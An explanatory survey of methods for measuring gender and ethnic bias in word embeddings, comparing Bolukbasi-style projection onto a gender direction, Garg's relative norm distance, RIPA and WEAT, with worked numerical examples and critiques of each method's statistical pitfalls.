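# Projection and relative-norm measures of gender and ethnic bias in word embeddings

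## Word embeddings and what it means to measure bias in them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. A program computes these vectors from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near each other, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Programmers use embeddings as a rough dictionary for software that has to handle meaning, such as search engines. Embeddings also reflect social patterns. In one made from Google News articles, for instance, the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vector for "female" than to the one for "male".

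Two influential papers used positions of this kind to measure gender and ethnic bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, scored a word by how far it lies along a line between words such as "he" and "she". Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared a word's distances from the average vectors of two groups' words. Both measures can be applied to the same table of word vectors, so a researcher needs to know whether the choice between them affects the result.

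### How text becomes vectors

Word embeddings are based on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics which holds that the words around a word determine its meaning. Word2vec, a program that researchers at Google published in 2013, turns this idea into a prediction task. Its skip-gram version, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) extended in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, goes through a text one word at a time and tries to predict each word's context, meaning the words near it. Matsui and Ferrara (2024) give an example in *Word embedding for social sciences*, using two short sentences about a stick and a rope. With a window of three words on either side, the context of "rope" is "bad", "away", "the", "used", "to" and "bring".

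During training, each word has two vectors, one for when it is the middle word of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. The program uses the middle word's vector and a neighbour's vector to calculate a probability that the two words occur together. It then adjusts the vectors so that pairs from the text get a high probability and randomly drawn pairs get a low one. Matsui and Ferrara call this prediction task a "fake" problem because its only use is to produce the vectors.

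This procedure explains why words with similar contexts end up close together. If "refugees" and "immigrants" appear among the same neighbours about equally often, the program should make nearly the same predictions for both words. Because a prediction depends on the middle word only through its vector, training pushes the two vectors towards the same place. This can happen even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, make this point about synonyms, which writers use in place of each other and seldom side by side.

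GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), the other widely used method, first counts how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole body of text. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Because of the logarithm, the difference between two words' vectors corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. In the paper's example, from a text of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is 0.085 times as likely. The ratios are close to 1 for "water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96), which do not distinguish ice from steam. By the same logic, the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" contains information about which words occur more often near one pronoun than near the other.

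Pennington and colleagues showed that regrouping the terms of skip-gram's training objective turns it into a sum over the same table of word co-occurrence counts that GloVe uses, so both methods use the same information.

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that counting how often "nurse" appears next to "male" or "female" is a misleading way to measure bias. People tend to leave common assumptions unsaid, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and a direct count would make nursing look like a man's job. The vector for "nurse" is nonetheless closer to "female", because its position depends on the whole range of contexts in which the word appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings may avoid this problem in some cases.

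### Length, distance and angle

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Real embeddings use more numbers (the Google News embedding has 300 per word), but the arithmetic is the same. In an invented example, "she" is at (0, 1), "he" is at (1, 0) and "nurse" is at (3, 4).

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same positions. For "nurse" and "she" it is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, and for "nurse" and "he" it is 3. The *norm* of a vector is its length, which for "nurse" is √(3² + 4²) = 5. "She" and "he" each have norm 1, so they are *unit vectors*. *Unit scaling* divides a vector by its norm, which keeps its direction and makes its length 1. For "nurse" the result is (0.6, 0.8).

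*Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between two points, which is the norm of the difference between their vectors. The distance from the scaled "nurse" to "she" is √(0.6² + 0.2²), about 0.63, and the distance to "he" is √(0.4² + 0.8²), about 0.89. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 with "she" and 3/5 = 0.6 with "he".

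Unlike the dot product, cosine similarity ignores vector length. Doubling "nurse" to (6, 8) doubles its dot product with "she" to 8 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. For unit vectors, the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a shorter distance always means a larger cosine. Scaled to length 1, "nurse" and "she" have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.40, so they are about 0.63 apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every word vector to length 1 before measuring anything, and so did Garg and colleagues, according to the 2017 preprint of their paper.

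The example unrealistically puts "she" and "he" at right angles. In a real embedding they lie close together, because both refer to people and occur in much the same sentences. Durrheim and colleagues explain that subtracting one group's average vector from the other's removes most of what the two share and leaves the difference in gender.

### What "bias" means here

In this literature, a *target word*, usually an occupation or an adjective, is biased if it has a stronger statistical association with one social group than with another. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "nurse" is fairly close to both "woman" and "man", since all three words concern human beings, so only a difference between the two distances suggests bias. They also set aside words that are gendered by definition. "Brother" should be closer to "man" than to "woman", so that difference doesn't count as bias.

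A word like "nurse" can be associated with women for at least two reasons. Most nurses are women, so writers who describe actual nurses will often write "she". Writers may also share a stereotype that makes nursing seem more female in print than it is in hospitals. Garg and colleagues found that occupations' scores correlate with both the share of women in the job and people's ratings of how stereotyped it is. A single word's score can't separate the two, so reading it as a measure of either prejudice or employment requires an added assumption.

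The number can harm people only when software acts on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone searches the web for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory offered 127 student pages that differed only in the names. An embedding can help the search engine recognise that "graduate research assistant" and "phd student" are related terms. But it also places computing terms nearer to male names than to female ones, so the engine would rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages were otherwise identical.

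### Two reasons to measure it

Bolukbasi and colleagues had problems like the one with that search engine in mind. They wanted to audit and then correct an embedding that many programmers were already using. Their correction aims to make a neutral word such as "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she", while keeping "father" associated with "man" and the embedding useful for other tasks. They measure bias partly to test whether the correction has worked.

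Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings, each trained on American text from one decade of the twentieth century, as a record of how writers had portrayed women and ethnic minorities. They write in their preprint that their aim, unlike that of the earlier paper, is "not to debias". James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of both papers, told Stanford News (2018) that embeddings could serve as a "microscope to study historical changes in stereotypes in our society". Historians, unlike auditors, need the scores to follow facts outside the text, and they need a given score to mean about the same thing in 1920 as in 1980. Garg and colleagues concede that the books and newspapers of 1910 may not fully reflect what the general public believed.

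Both kinds of work continue, even though the language models behind current chatbots compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) releases updated GloVe vectors and argues that fixed embeddings remain valuable where data or computing power is scarce and where researchers want to interpret the result. Among historical studies, *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate embedding for each year of Japanese publishing from 1900 and scores words by the difference between their cosine similarities to female and to male words. Words for work and politics became less associated with women before 1945 and more so afterwards, while words for the home showed no significant change. *Increasingly separate spheres?* follows gender in Chinese state news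 from 1990 to 2023. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* and *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* are closer to auditing. The first adapts the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues to Arabic, and the second runs association tests on Icelandic vectors.

### Three choices in every measurement

*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) breaks the measurement of bias in word embeddings into three steps, each of which requires a decision.

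The researcher first chooses an embedding, which means choosing a body of text and a training method. Earlier studies differ on how much this choice matters. Joseph and Morgan cite one in which removing particular documents from the training text reduced gender bias, and several in which changing the text made little difference to the results.

Researchers next choose *group words* to stand for each social group. For gender, these may be just "she" and "he" or longer lists. Garg and colleagues used twenty words for each gender, including "daughter", "aunt" and "herself" for women. For ethnic groups, researchers commonly use names. Joseph and Morgan report that longer lists generally give better measurements and that results tend to be stable as long as the lists are reasonable.

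The remaining component is the *word-position measure*, the rule that turns the target word's vector and the group words into one number. In the invented example, the scaled "nurse" reaches 0.14 along a unit arrow that points from "he" towards "she". Its distance from "she" minus its distance from "he" is −0.26. Both numbers place the word on the women's side, but they differ in size, and their signs differ because a negative number on the second scale means closer to women. It takes algebra and data to determine whether such rules also agree on the order of a hundred occupations, or on which of them are neutral. What follows is mainly about the word-position measure and discusses the embedding and the group words where they affect it.

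### Three statistics that are easy to confuse

Researchers use correlation to compare measures with one another and with census or survey figures. *Pearson's r* measures how closely paired values fall on a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line. In a regression with one predictor, *R-squared* is the square of r and gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. *Spearman's rank correlation* is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever two lists put the items in the same order, however uneven the gaps between the values.

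Some papers in this literature have confused r with r-squared. Garg and colleagues report an r-squared of 0.499 between the gender scores of occupations and the percentage of women in them, which corresponds to an r of about 0.71. Durrheim and colleagues give the same result as "r = .50". Joseph and Morgan write that Garg and colleagues found correlations of .65 for beliefs about gender and .15 for beliefs about ethnicity. Those figures match r-squared values of 0.655 and 0.146 in the original, or an r of about 0.81 and 0.38. The gender result is about twice the ethnic one in r, but more than four times in r-squared. The error can also make a newer study's result look stronger by comparison. Sakai and colleagues report an r of 0.364 between their scores for 18 Japanese occupations and women's share of those jobs, which is an r-squared of only 0.13.

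Adding the same amount to every word's score does not change r, r-squared or Spearman's correlation. Two measures can therefore correlate perfectly and still have different *zero points*, the scores that count as neutral between the groups, so that an occupation leans towards women on one measure and towards men on the other.

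## Scoring a word by its position along a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the line between the words "she" and "he", which are both frequent and have few other meanings. From the 3 million entries of the Google News embedding, they took the 50,000 most frequent and kept only words and phrases of fewer than 20 lower-case letters. They scaled each of the remaining 26,377 vectors to length 1.

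Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction from male to female, and an occupation's projection onto that direction gives its position. In a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, the occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", while those furthest towards "he" included "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". A GloVe embedding trained on web pages ranked the occupations similarly (Spearman's correlation was 0.81), so the pattern did not come only from that model or corpus. The positions also correlate with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is.

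### Why one pair is not enough

The vector difference between the words in a single pair, such as "woman" and "man", reflects more than gender. "Man" can also be an exclamation ("oh man!"), a verb ("man the station") or a word for people of either gender. If gender were the only difference within each pair, every pair would have the same vector difference. "Grandmother" minus "grandfather" would equal "gal" minus "guy", because the meaning shared by the two words in each pair would cancel out.

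Bolukbasi and colleagues call this picture a caricature and give three reasons why real pair differences are not parallel. Some words have a second sense, as "grandfather" does in "to grandfather a regulation". Some pairs have their own associations. For example, "babysit" is closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" by a wider margin than for other pairs. Finally, the word counts behind the vectors are noisy because any body of text is a finite sample.

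To test how well individual pairs of gendered words work, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to suggest words that are gendered by definition (such as "waitress") and words with a gender stereotype (such as "sewing" and "football"). From each set they kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often. A pair classifies a word correctly if the word is closer to the pair's member of the same gender. For unit vectors, this happens exactly when the word's projection onto the difference between the pair's vectors has the right sign.

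| Pair | Correct on words gendered by definition | Correct on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so every pair contains a good deal of information about gender. With only 100 words in each set, differences of two or three points mean little, and "daughter"–"son" is not clearly better than "she"–"he". The weak results are more informative, since "Mary"–"John" does much worse on definitions than on stereotypes, while "female"–"male" does worse on stereotypes.

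### Combining ten pairs into one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues combine the ten pairs with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points spreads out most. They first compute the mean of each pair's two vectors and subtract it from both. This leaves half the pair difference for one word and the same vector with the opposite sign for the other. The gender direction, g, is then the unit vector v that makes this sum as large as possible:

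Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)²

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two words of pair i.

Centring each pair on its own mean preserves the component that the pairs share. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of all the points, and if the points were ten vectors that each ran from a male word to a female one, that step would remove the shared component. With both halves of every centred pair in the set, the average is already zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. The method does not determine which end of g is female, since −v gives the same sum as v, so the researcher has to choose.

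One direction is enough to represent gender only if the pair differences mostly lie along it. In the Google News embedding, the first principal component accounts for the majority of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other component. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues made 1,000 draws of ten random vectors in 300 dimensions. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each component accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance, and the shares decline gradually.

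This check shows that the differences lie near one line, but not that they point the same way along it, because squaring discards the sign. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that g can miss the difference between the groups altogether. In a version of their example with simple numbers, the two women's words are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners are at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The women's words are on the left and the men's are on the right, but the pair differences, (−2, 4) and (−2, −4), are longer vertically than horizontally, so the first component is the vertical axis.

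A target word on the vertical axis then gets the highest possible bias score, even though it has the same average cosine similarity to both groups. A word on the horizontal axis scores 0, even though it lies entirely on one group's side. The first component accounts for 80% of the variance in this example, so checking for a dominant component would not have revealed the problem. Averaging the differences, which keeps their signs, would have given the horizontal axis.

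The ten Google News pairs probably don't have this problem, since each sorts at least 75% of the crowd's words correctly. The method went wrong in BERT, a language model that computes a word's vector from its context. Schröder and colleagues found very low correlations between the directions of 25 gender pairs. The first component mostly followed two pairs that differed sharply from the rest, and it represented the other 23 better when those two were removed. They recommend checking how well the component matches the individual pairs before using it. According to *The SAME score* (2022), the direction is likely to mislead when the words within each group vary more than the groups differ from each other.

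### The word score and DirectBias

A word's score is cos(w, g), which equals the dot product w · g for unit vectors. If g points towards the female end, a positive score places the word on the female side. The sign can be wrong even for obvious cases. In the Google News embedding, "male" has a positive score, although "female" has a higher one. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the cause. Comparing two words' scores is therefore safer than comparing one word's score with zero.

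To rate a whole embedding, they average over a list N of words that ought to be neutral for the purpose at hand:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over the words in N, |N| is the number of words, and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1, the measure is the average absolute value of the scores. At c = 0, a word counts as 0 if it is exactly perpendicular to g and as 1 otherwise, however small its component along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. Exponents above 1 shrink small scores more than large ones, so a few strongly gendered words dominate the average. For example, scores of 0.3 and 0.03 differ by a factor of 10 at c = 1 but by a factor of 100 at c = 2.

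The absolute value stops female and male words from cancelling out. Two occupations at 0.3 and −0.3 have an average score of zero, but their DirectBias at c = 1 is 0.3. But it also removes the information about which gender the words lean towards, so an embedding in which every job leans male can have the same DirectBias as one in which half lean male and half lean female.

For 327 occupations, DirectBias at c = 1 was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues take as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial component along g. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. Vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine with g of about 0.046, so the occupations' average is less than twice what chance would produce. This baseline is rough because real word vectors don't spread out evenly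 in all directions. The average can also be small even if a few occupations have a large component along g.

### Similarity between neutral words

Gender can also make two neutral words more similar to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. They projected the occupations onto the difference between "softball" and "football". The five nearest the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Pitchers play softball, but the only connection between "receptionist" and "softball" is that both words lean female.

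Their measure of this effect splits each word vector into a part along g and a remainder, w⊥ = w − (w · g)g. It then compares the original similarity of two words with the cosine similarity of their remainders:

β(w, v) = [w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / (w · v)

Suppose two words have scores of 0.3 and 0.4 on g and a similarity of 0.200. The parts along g contribute 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.120, which leaves 0.080. Scaling the remainders back to length 1 raises this to about 0.092. So β is (0.200 − 0.092)/0.200, and gender accounts for about 54% of the similarity.

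For "softball", β was 67% with "receptionist", 38% with "homemaker" and 35% with "waitress", but −1% with "pitcher". For "football", it was 42% with "maestro", 31% with "businessman" and 2% with "footballer". These values fit common sense, but Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent record of how much of a similarity is due to gender. They also warn that two words that both lean male, such as "mathematician" and "geometry", can still be similar for good reasons. Because β is a fraction of the original similarity, a high percentage can reflect a small change in similarity between two words that were never very similar. The measure also misses any gender association that g fails to capture, because that association stays in the remainders.

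### Averaging the pairs

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, use a simpler construction. They replace the principal component with the plain average of the pair differences:

g = (1/|P|) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

P is the set of word pairs, and each pair consists of a male word, p₁, followed by a female word, p₂, so positive scores are masculine. The ten gender pairs are man–woman, men–women, he–she, him–her, his–her, his–hers, boy–girl, boys–girls, male–female and masculine–feminine. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues' list, this one has no first names or family words. "Softball" and "tennis" fall on the feminine side, "soccer" is nearly perpendicular to the gender direction, and "hockey", "boxing" and "baseball" fall on the masculine side.

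Kozlowski and colleagues scale the word vectors to length 1 and treat the projection as a cosine. The projection is strictly a cosine only if the averaged direction is also scaled to length 1. Leaving out this step multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the words or any correlation.

They found that averaging six to ten pairs matched survey answers more closely than any single pair. They also considered giving each pair its own weight, chosen to predict survey answers. This would necessarily improve the match, but they judged it too fragile for historical work because readers from earlier periods, such as 1900, can't be surveyed.

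Like Garg and colleagues, Kozlowski and colleagues want to study associations rather than remove them. They build directions for class and race in the same way, using pairs such as rich–poor for class. Each direction captures only a small part of what words mean. In the Google News embedding, the gender direction accounts for 0.57% of the variance across all words. The average for a dimension of a 300-dimensional space is 0.33%, and the best possible single direction in this embedding accounts for 3.65%.

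Researchers still use this approach. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared news text with Google Images for 2,986 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". They credit their gender dimension to Kozlowski and colleagues but compute it as the difference between a category's average cosine distances to five female and five male words. When all the vectors have length 1, this is equivalent to projecting the category onto the difference between the two lists' averages. The text scores correlated at 0.5 with the gender balance of the faces in the images.

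Guilbeault and colleagues also rescaled the text scores so that the most female category scored −1 and the most male scored 1. The usual way to do this puts zero halfway between the two extremes, which may not be the point where a category is equally close to both lists. The position of zero does not affect the correlation, but it does affect their finding that 56% of categories lean male in news text. They report that their results held with other ways of rescaling.

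The follow-up *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) adds a young–old dimension and moves from fixed embeddings to language models. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87.

### Keeping the length of the target word

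All these scores depend only on the direction of the target word's vector. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that its length contains information too. Their measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA), is the dot product of the unscaled word vector with a unit bias direction b:

RIPA(w) = w · b = ‖w‖ cos(w, b)

Here ‖w‖ is the norm of w. The direction b is the first principal component of the pair differences or, with a single pair of words x and y, (x − y)/‖x − y‖. In the invented example with "nurse" at (3, 4), "she" at (0, 1) and "he" at (1, 0), the cosine is 0.14 and RIPA is 0.71. Doubling the "nurse" vector raises RIPA to 1.41. The two scores have the same sign if they use the same direction, but they can rank words differently, because a word with a long vector and a small cosine can have a higher RIPA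 than one with a short vector and a larger cosine.

The reason for keeping the length comes from what skip-gram learns. Its training roughly fits the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector to the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that this fit is perfect, and that each word's neighbour vector is λ times its main vector. For a single pair, RIPA then works out as

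RIPA(w) = log[p(w|x) / p(w|y)] / (λ‖x − y‖)

where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. Under these assumptions, the RIPA of "nurse" is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the word is to appear near "she" than near "he". Dividing by the length of the "nurse" vector would break that relationship.

### Does WEAT overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh and colleagues also use this reasoning to argue that the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, systematically overestimates bias. WEAT scores a word by its average cosine similarity to one group's words minus its average similarity to the other's.

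Their first argument is that WEAT's score depends on the lengths of the group words' vectors. The squared norm of a word vector varies linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so two group words of unequal frequency have vectors of unequal length. Suppose "door" has a norm of 5 and a dot product of 2 with both group words, x and y, which makes it unbiased by their definition. If x has a norm of 4 and y has a norm of 5, the two cosines are 0.10 and 0.08. WEAT then gives "door" a score of 0.02 towards x only because x has the shorter vector.

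The algebra is right, but it shows that the score's zero point is shifted, not that the score overestimates bias in general. If the dot products were 1.9 with x and 2.1 with y, the word would lean towards y, but the cosines would be 0.095 and 0.084, so the score would still point towards x. For a word that leans strongly towards y, the same shift would make the bias look smaller than it is. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most texts. Names common in a large and a small ethnic group may well differ more in frequency.

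The second argument concerns WEAT's effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of two lists of target words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. With one word in each list, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the effect size is 2 or −2, however small the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore get opposite results, both highly significant, by changing the group words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the group words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man".

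This defect of the effect size occurs only with lists of one word, and it does not affect the scores of individual words. The reversal came from the choice of group words, which can affect RIPA too. Ethayarajh and colleagues call RIPA robust to that choice if the word pairs have roughly the same difference vector, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found that pair differences are not parallel in practice. The comparison of "door" and "curtain" reports WEAT results but no RIPA scores.

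Ethayarajh and colleagues extend their first argument to the cosine in DirectBias, where it holds only in part. If "door" has equal dot products with x and y, its dot product and cosine with x − y are both zero, whatever the length of "door". Scaling the target word therefore cannot make a neutral word score as biased, but scaling the group words x and y before subtracting them can, because it changes the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did scale them.

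An experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues also shows how far real embeddings depart from the assumptions behind RIPA. They trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and compared each word's RIPA in the embedding with the value calculated from word counts with the formula. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average absolute values were almost the same, 0.125 from the counts and 0.119 in the embedding. The embedding's average was higher for 68 stereotyped words (0.450, compared with 0.253 from the counts) and for 164 words such as "queen" and "dad" (0.522, compared with 0.231). Negative scores mean female, and "nurse" scored −0.190 from the counts but −1.047 in the embedding. "Architect" was slightly female from the counts, at −0.063, but male in the embedding, at 0.162.

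They attribute the increase to training, which also pulls together words that share many neighbours. The exact amounts depend on their estimates of two constants in the formula. Even so, the argument for keeping the length depends on that formula, which fits poorly for words such as "nurse", whose bias researchers most want to measure.

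## Scoring a word by its distance from two group averages

Garg and colleagues represent each gender by the average of the vectors for its group words, instead of using a gender direction. They then measure how much closer a target word's vector is to one average than to the other. They call the result the *relative norm distance* because the distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference.

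### Building the score

The calculation uses only single words in lower case, with every vector scaled to length 1. Garg and colleagues then average the vectors of each gender's 20 group words. (The preprint's women's list contains "femen", probably a slip for "females".) The two averages are the *group vectors*, v₁ and v₂. For a list M of target words, the formula is

relative norm distance = Σ (‖w − v₁‖₂ − ‖w − v₂‖₂)

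where the sum runs over the words w in M. The small 2 is a label for the Euclidean norm, the ordinary straight-line length. It is easy to misread as a square.

The earlier invented example needs a second word for each gender. Let "she" be at (0, 1) and "her" at (0.28, 0.96), and let "he" be at (1, 0) and "him" at (0.8, −0.6). All four have length 1. The women's group vector is (0.14, 0.98) and the men's is (0.9, −0.3). The scaled "nurse", at (0.6, 0.8), lies 0.49 from the women's vector and 1.14 from the men's. With men as group one and women as group two, its score is 1.14 − 0.49 = 0.65. Squaring the distances by mistake would give 1.06.

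A positive score means that the word is closer to group two. In the charts of Garg and colleagues, more positive means more associated with women, which fits the formula if women are group two. The paper's verbal summary instead gives the score as the distance for women minus the distance for men, with negative values still meaning an association with men. But that subtraction would give a positive value for a word closer to men, because the word is further from women. Programming the measure from the summary instead of the formula would therefore reverse every sign.

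The summary also differs from the formula in its first example, which averages a word's distances to the individual group words instead of taking one distance to the group words' average. For "nurse", averaging the distances gives 0.66 rather than 0.65.

The formula also adds up the scores of the target words, while the summary averages them. For a list of fixed length, the two results differ only by a constant factor. In both cases, the scores of words that lean in opposite directions cancel out, unlike in DirectBias.

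Garg and colleagues do not rescale the group vectors after averaging. An average of unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless all the vectors are identical, because the parts that point in different directions partly cancel. In the example, the women's group vector has length 0.99 and the men's has length 0.95, because "he" and "him" are further apart than "she" and "her". Longer lists usually give shorter group vectors. If 20 words have an average cosine similarity of 0.4 with one another, their group vector has length √((1 + 19 × 0.4)/20), or about 0.66. The length of a group vector thus depends on how similar the chosen words are and is unaffected by the target word.

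The averages don't require matched pairs of words, unlike the gender directions of Bolukbasi and colleagues and of Kozlowski and colleagues. Joseph and Morgan point out this difference in their comparison of published measures. The difference matters little for gender, where "aunt" has an obvious partner in "uncle", but it matters more for ethnicity, because a surname such as "Chen" has no natural counterpart among White surnames.

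### Comparing one decade with another

Garg and colleagues use nine embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, built from Google Books and the genre-balanced Corpus of Historical American English. The embeddings are trained separately, so the first number in a vector may not mean the same thing in 1910 as in 1990. This doesn't affect the relative norm distance, because rotating a whole embedding leaves every distance inside it unchanged. The researchers compute new group vectors within each decade and compare only the resulting scores. A projection would also be unaffected if its direction were recomputed for each decade.

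For example, they scored a long list of adjectives, mostly personality traits, by relative norm distance between men and women in each decade. They then calculated Pearson's r between the scores for every pair of decades. The correlation would stay high if adjectives such as "gentle" and "logical" kept their places relative to the others.

Neighbouring decades generally had the most similar scores, but the correlations fell into two blocks, divided between the 1960s and the 1970s. The change between those two decades was larger than between any other neighbouring pair and was statistically significant (P < 0.0001). Garg and colleagues connect it with the women's movement, which was at its height in those years.

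The match in timing can't establish that the movement caused the change, and the researchers describe their work as exploratory. A change in the kind of text used to train the embeddings could also produce a break. But scores based on Hispanic surnames changed more steadily over the century, and scores based on Asian surnames shifted at different dates. A general change in the source text would probably have affected all three sets of scores at once.

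The adjectives most associated with women also changed. "Charming", "placid", "delicate" and "sweet" were in the top ten in both 1910 and 1950, but only "soft" was in the top ten in both 1950 and 1990. The 1990 list includes "maternal", "caring" and "emotional", which are familiar stereotypes, but also "morbid" and "artificial", which are harder to explain.

Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the rank of any one word. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top 100 in 1990, while "emotional" became more associated with women. These changes fit the history of the two words, but in the Google News embedding "hysterical" is more associated with women than "emotional" is. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrate on large shifts between embeddings.

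The researchers found that the scores of adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved towards women by 0.005 per decade between 1960 and 1990. They calculate that at this rate these words would be equally associated with women and men a little after 2020. Unlike the correlations between decades, that date depends on a score of zero being truly neutral. It also depends on a very small trend continuing unchanged for decades.

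The relative norm distance also has no margin of error for the positions of the word vectors. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate that margin for GloVe vectors. It is wider for rare words. When they measured anti-Asian bias in each decade of the historical corpus, they found no significant trend. This does not overturn the earlier results, because they used a different training method and a cosine score. They also did not repeat the analysis of adjectives for women. Still, a trend line through nine scores may be less certain than it looks, especially when the group words are surnames.

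### Comparing average cosines

A closely related family of measures uses cosine similarity in place of distance. It includes the word score of WEAT, the test that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. For a word w and two lists of group words, A and B, the score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) − mean of cos(w, b)

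The *word association score* is a word's mean cosine with the words a in A minus its mean cosine with the words b in B. In the example, "nurse" has cosines of 0.80 and 0.94 with the two women's words, and of 0.60 and 0 with the two men's words. Its score is 0.87 − 0.30 = 0.57.

The full test uses these scores to compare two lists of target words. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people link words from different categories. In one test, the target words were eight mathematics words, such as "algebra", and eight arts words, such as "poetry". The group words were eight male and eight female words. The test adds up the scores of the mathematics words and subtracts the total for the arts words.

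To check whether chance could explain the result, the test uses all 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 target words into two lists of eight. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the original lists. For mathematics and arts, Caliskan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 and an effect size of 1.06, with the arts words more female. The Implicit Association Test had given an effect size of 0.82 for 28,108 people. The researchers caution that the two effect sizes do not mean the same thing, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words. A small p-value shows that the two lists differ overall, but it does not show that any particular word, such as "algebra", is biased.

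To compare individual occupations with census figures, Caliskan and colleagues used another version, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It divides a word's association score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the group words. Because each word has its own divisor, a word with a smaller but more consistent difference between the groups can move ahead of one with a larger difference. Suppose one occupation has cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 with two women's words and 0.20 and 0.10 with two men's words. Another has 0.21 and 0.19 with the women's words and 0.16 and 0.14 with the men's. The first has the larger association score, 0.10 against 0.05. After the division, the first scores about 1.4 and the second about 1.9, because the second word's cosines are less spread out.

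Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, write mean cosines in a form that connects them with group vectors. When all the word vectors have length 1, a word's mean cosine with a list equals its dot product with the list's average vector:

(w · a₁ + w · a₂)/2 = w · (a₁ + a₂)/2

For "nurse" and the women's group vector, the dot product is 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.868. This equals the mean of the unrounded cosines between "nurse" and the group's two words, but only if the group vector is not rescaled to length 1. The word association score can therefore use the same group vectors as the relative norm distance, with a dot product in place of each distance.

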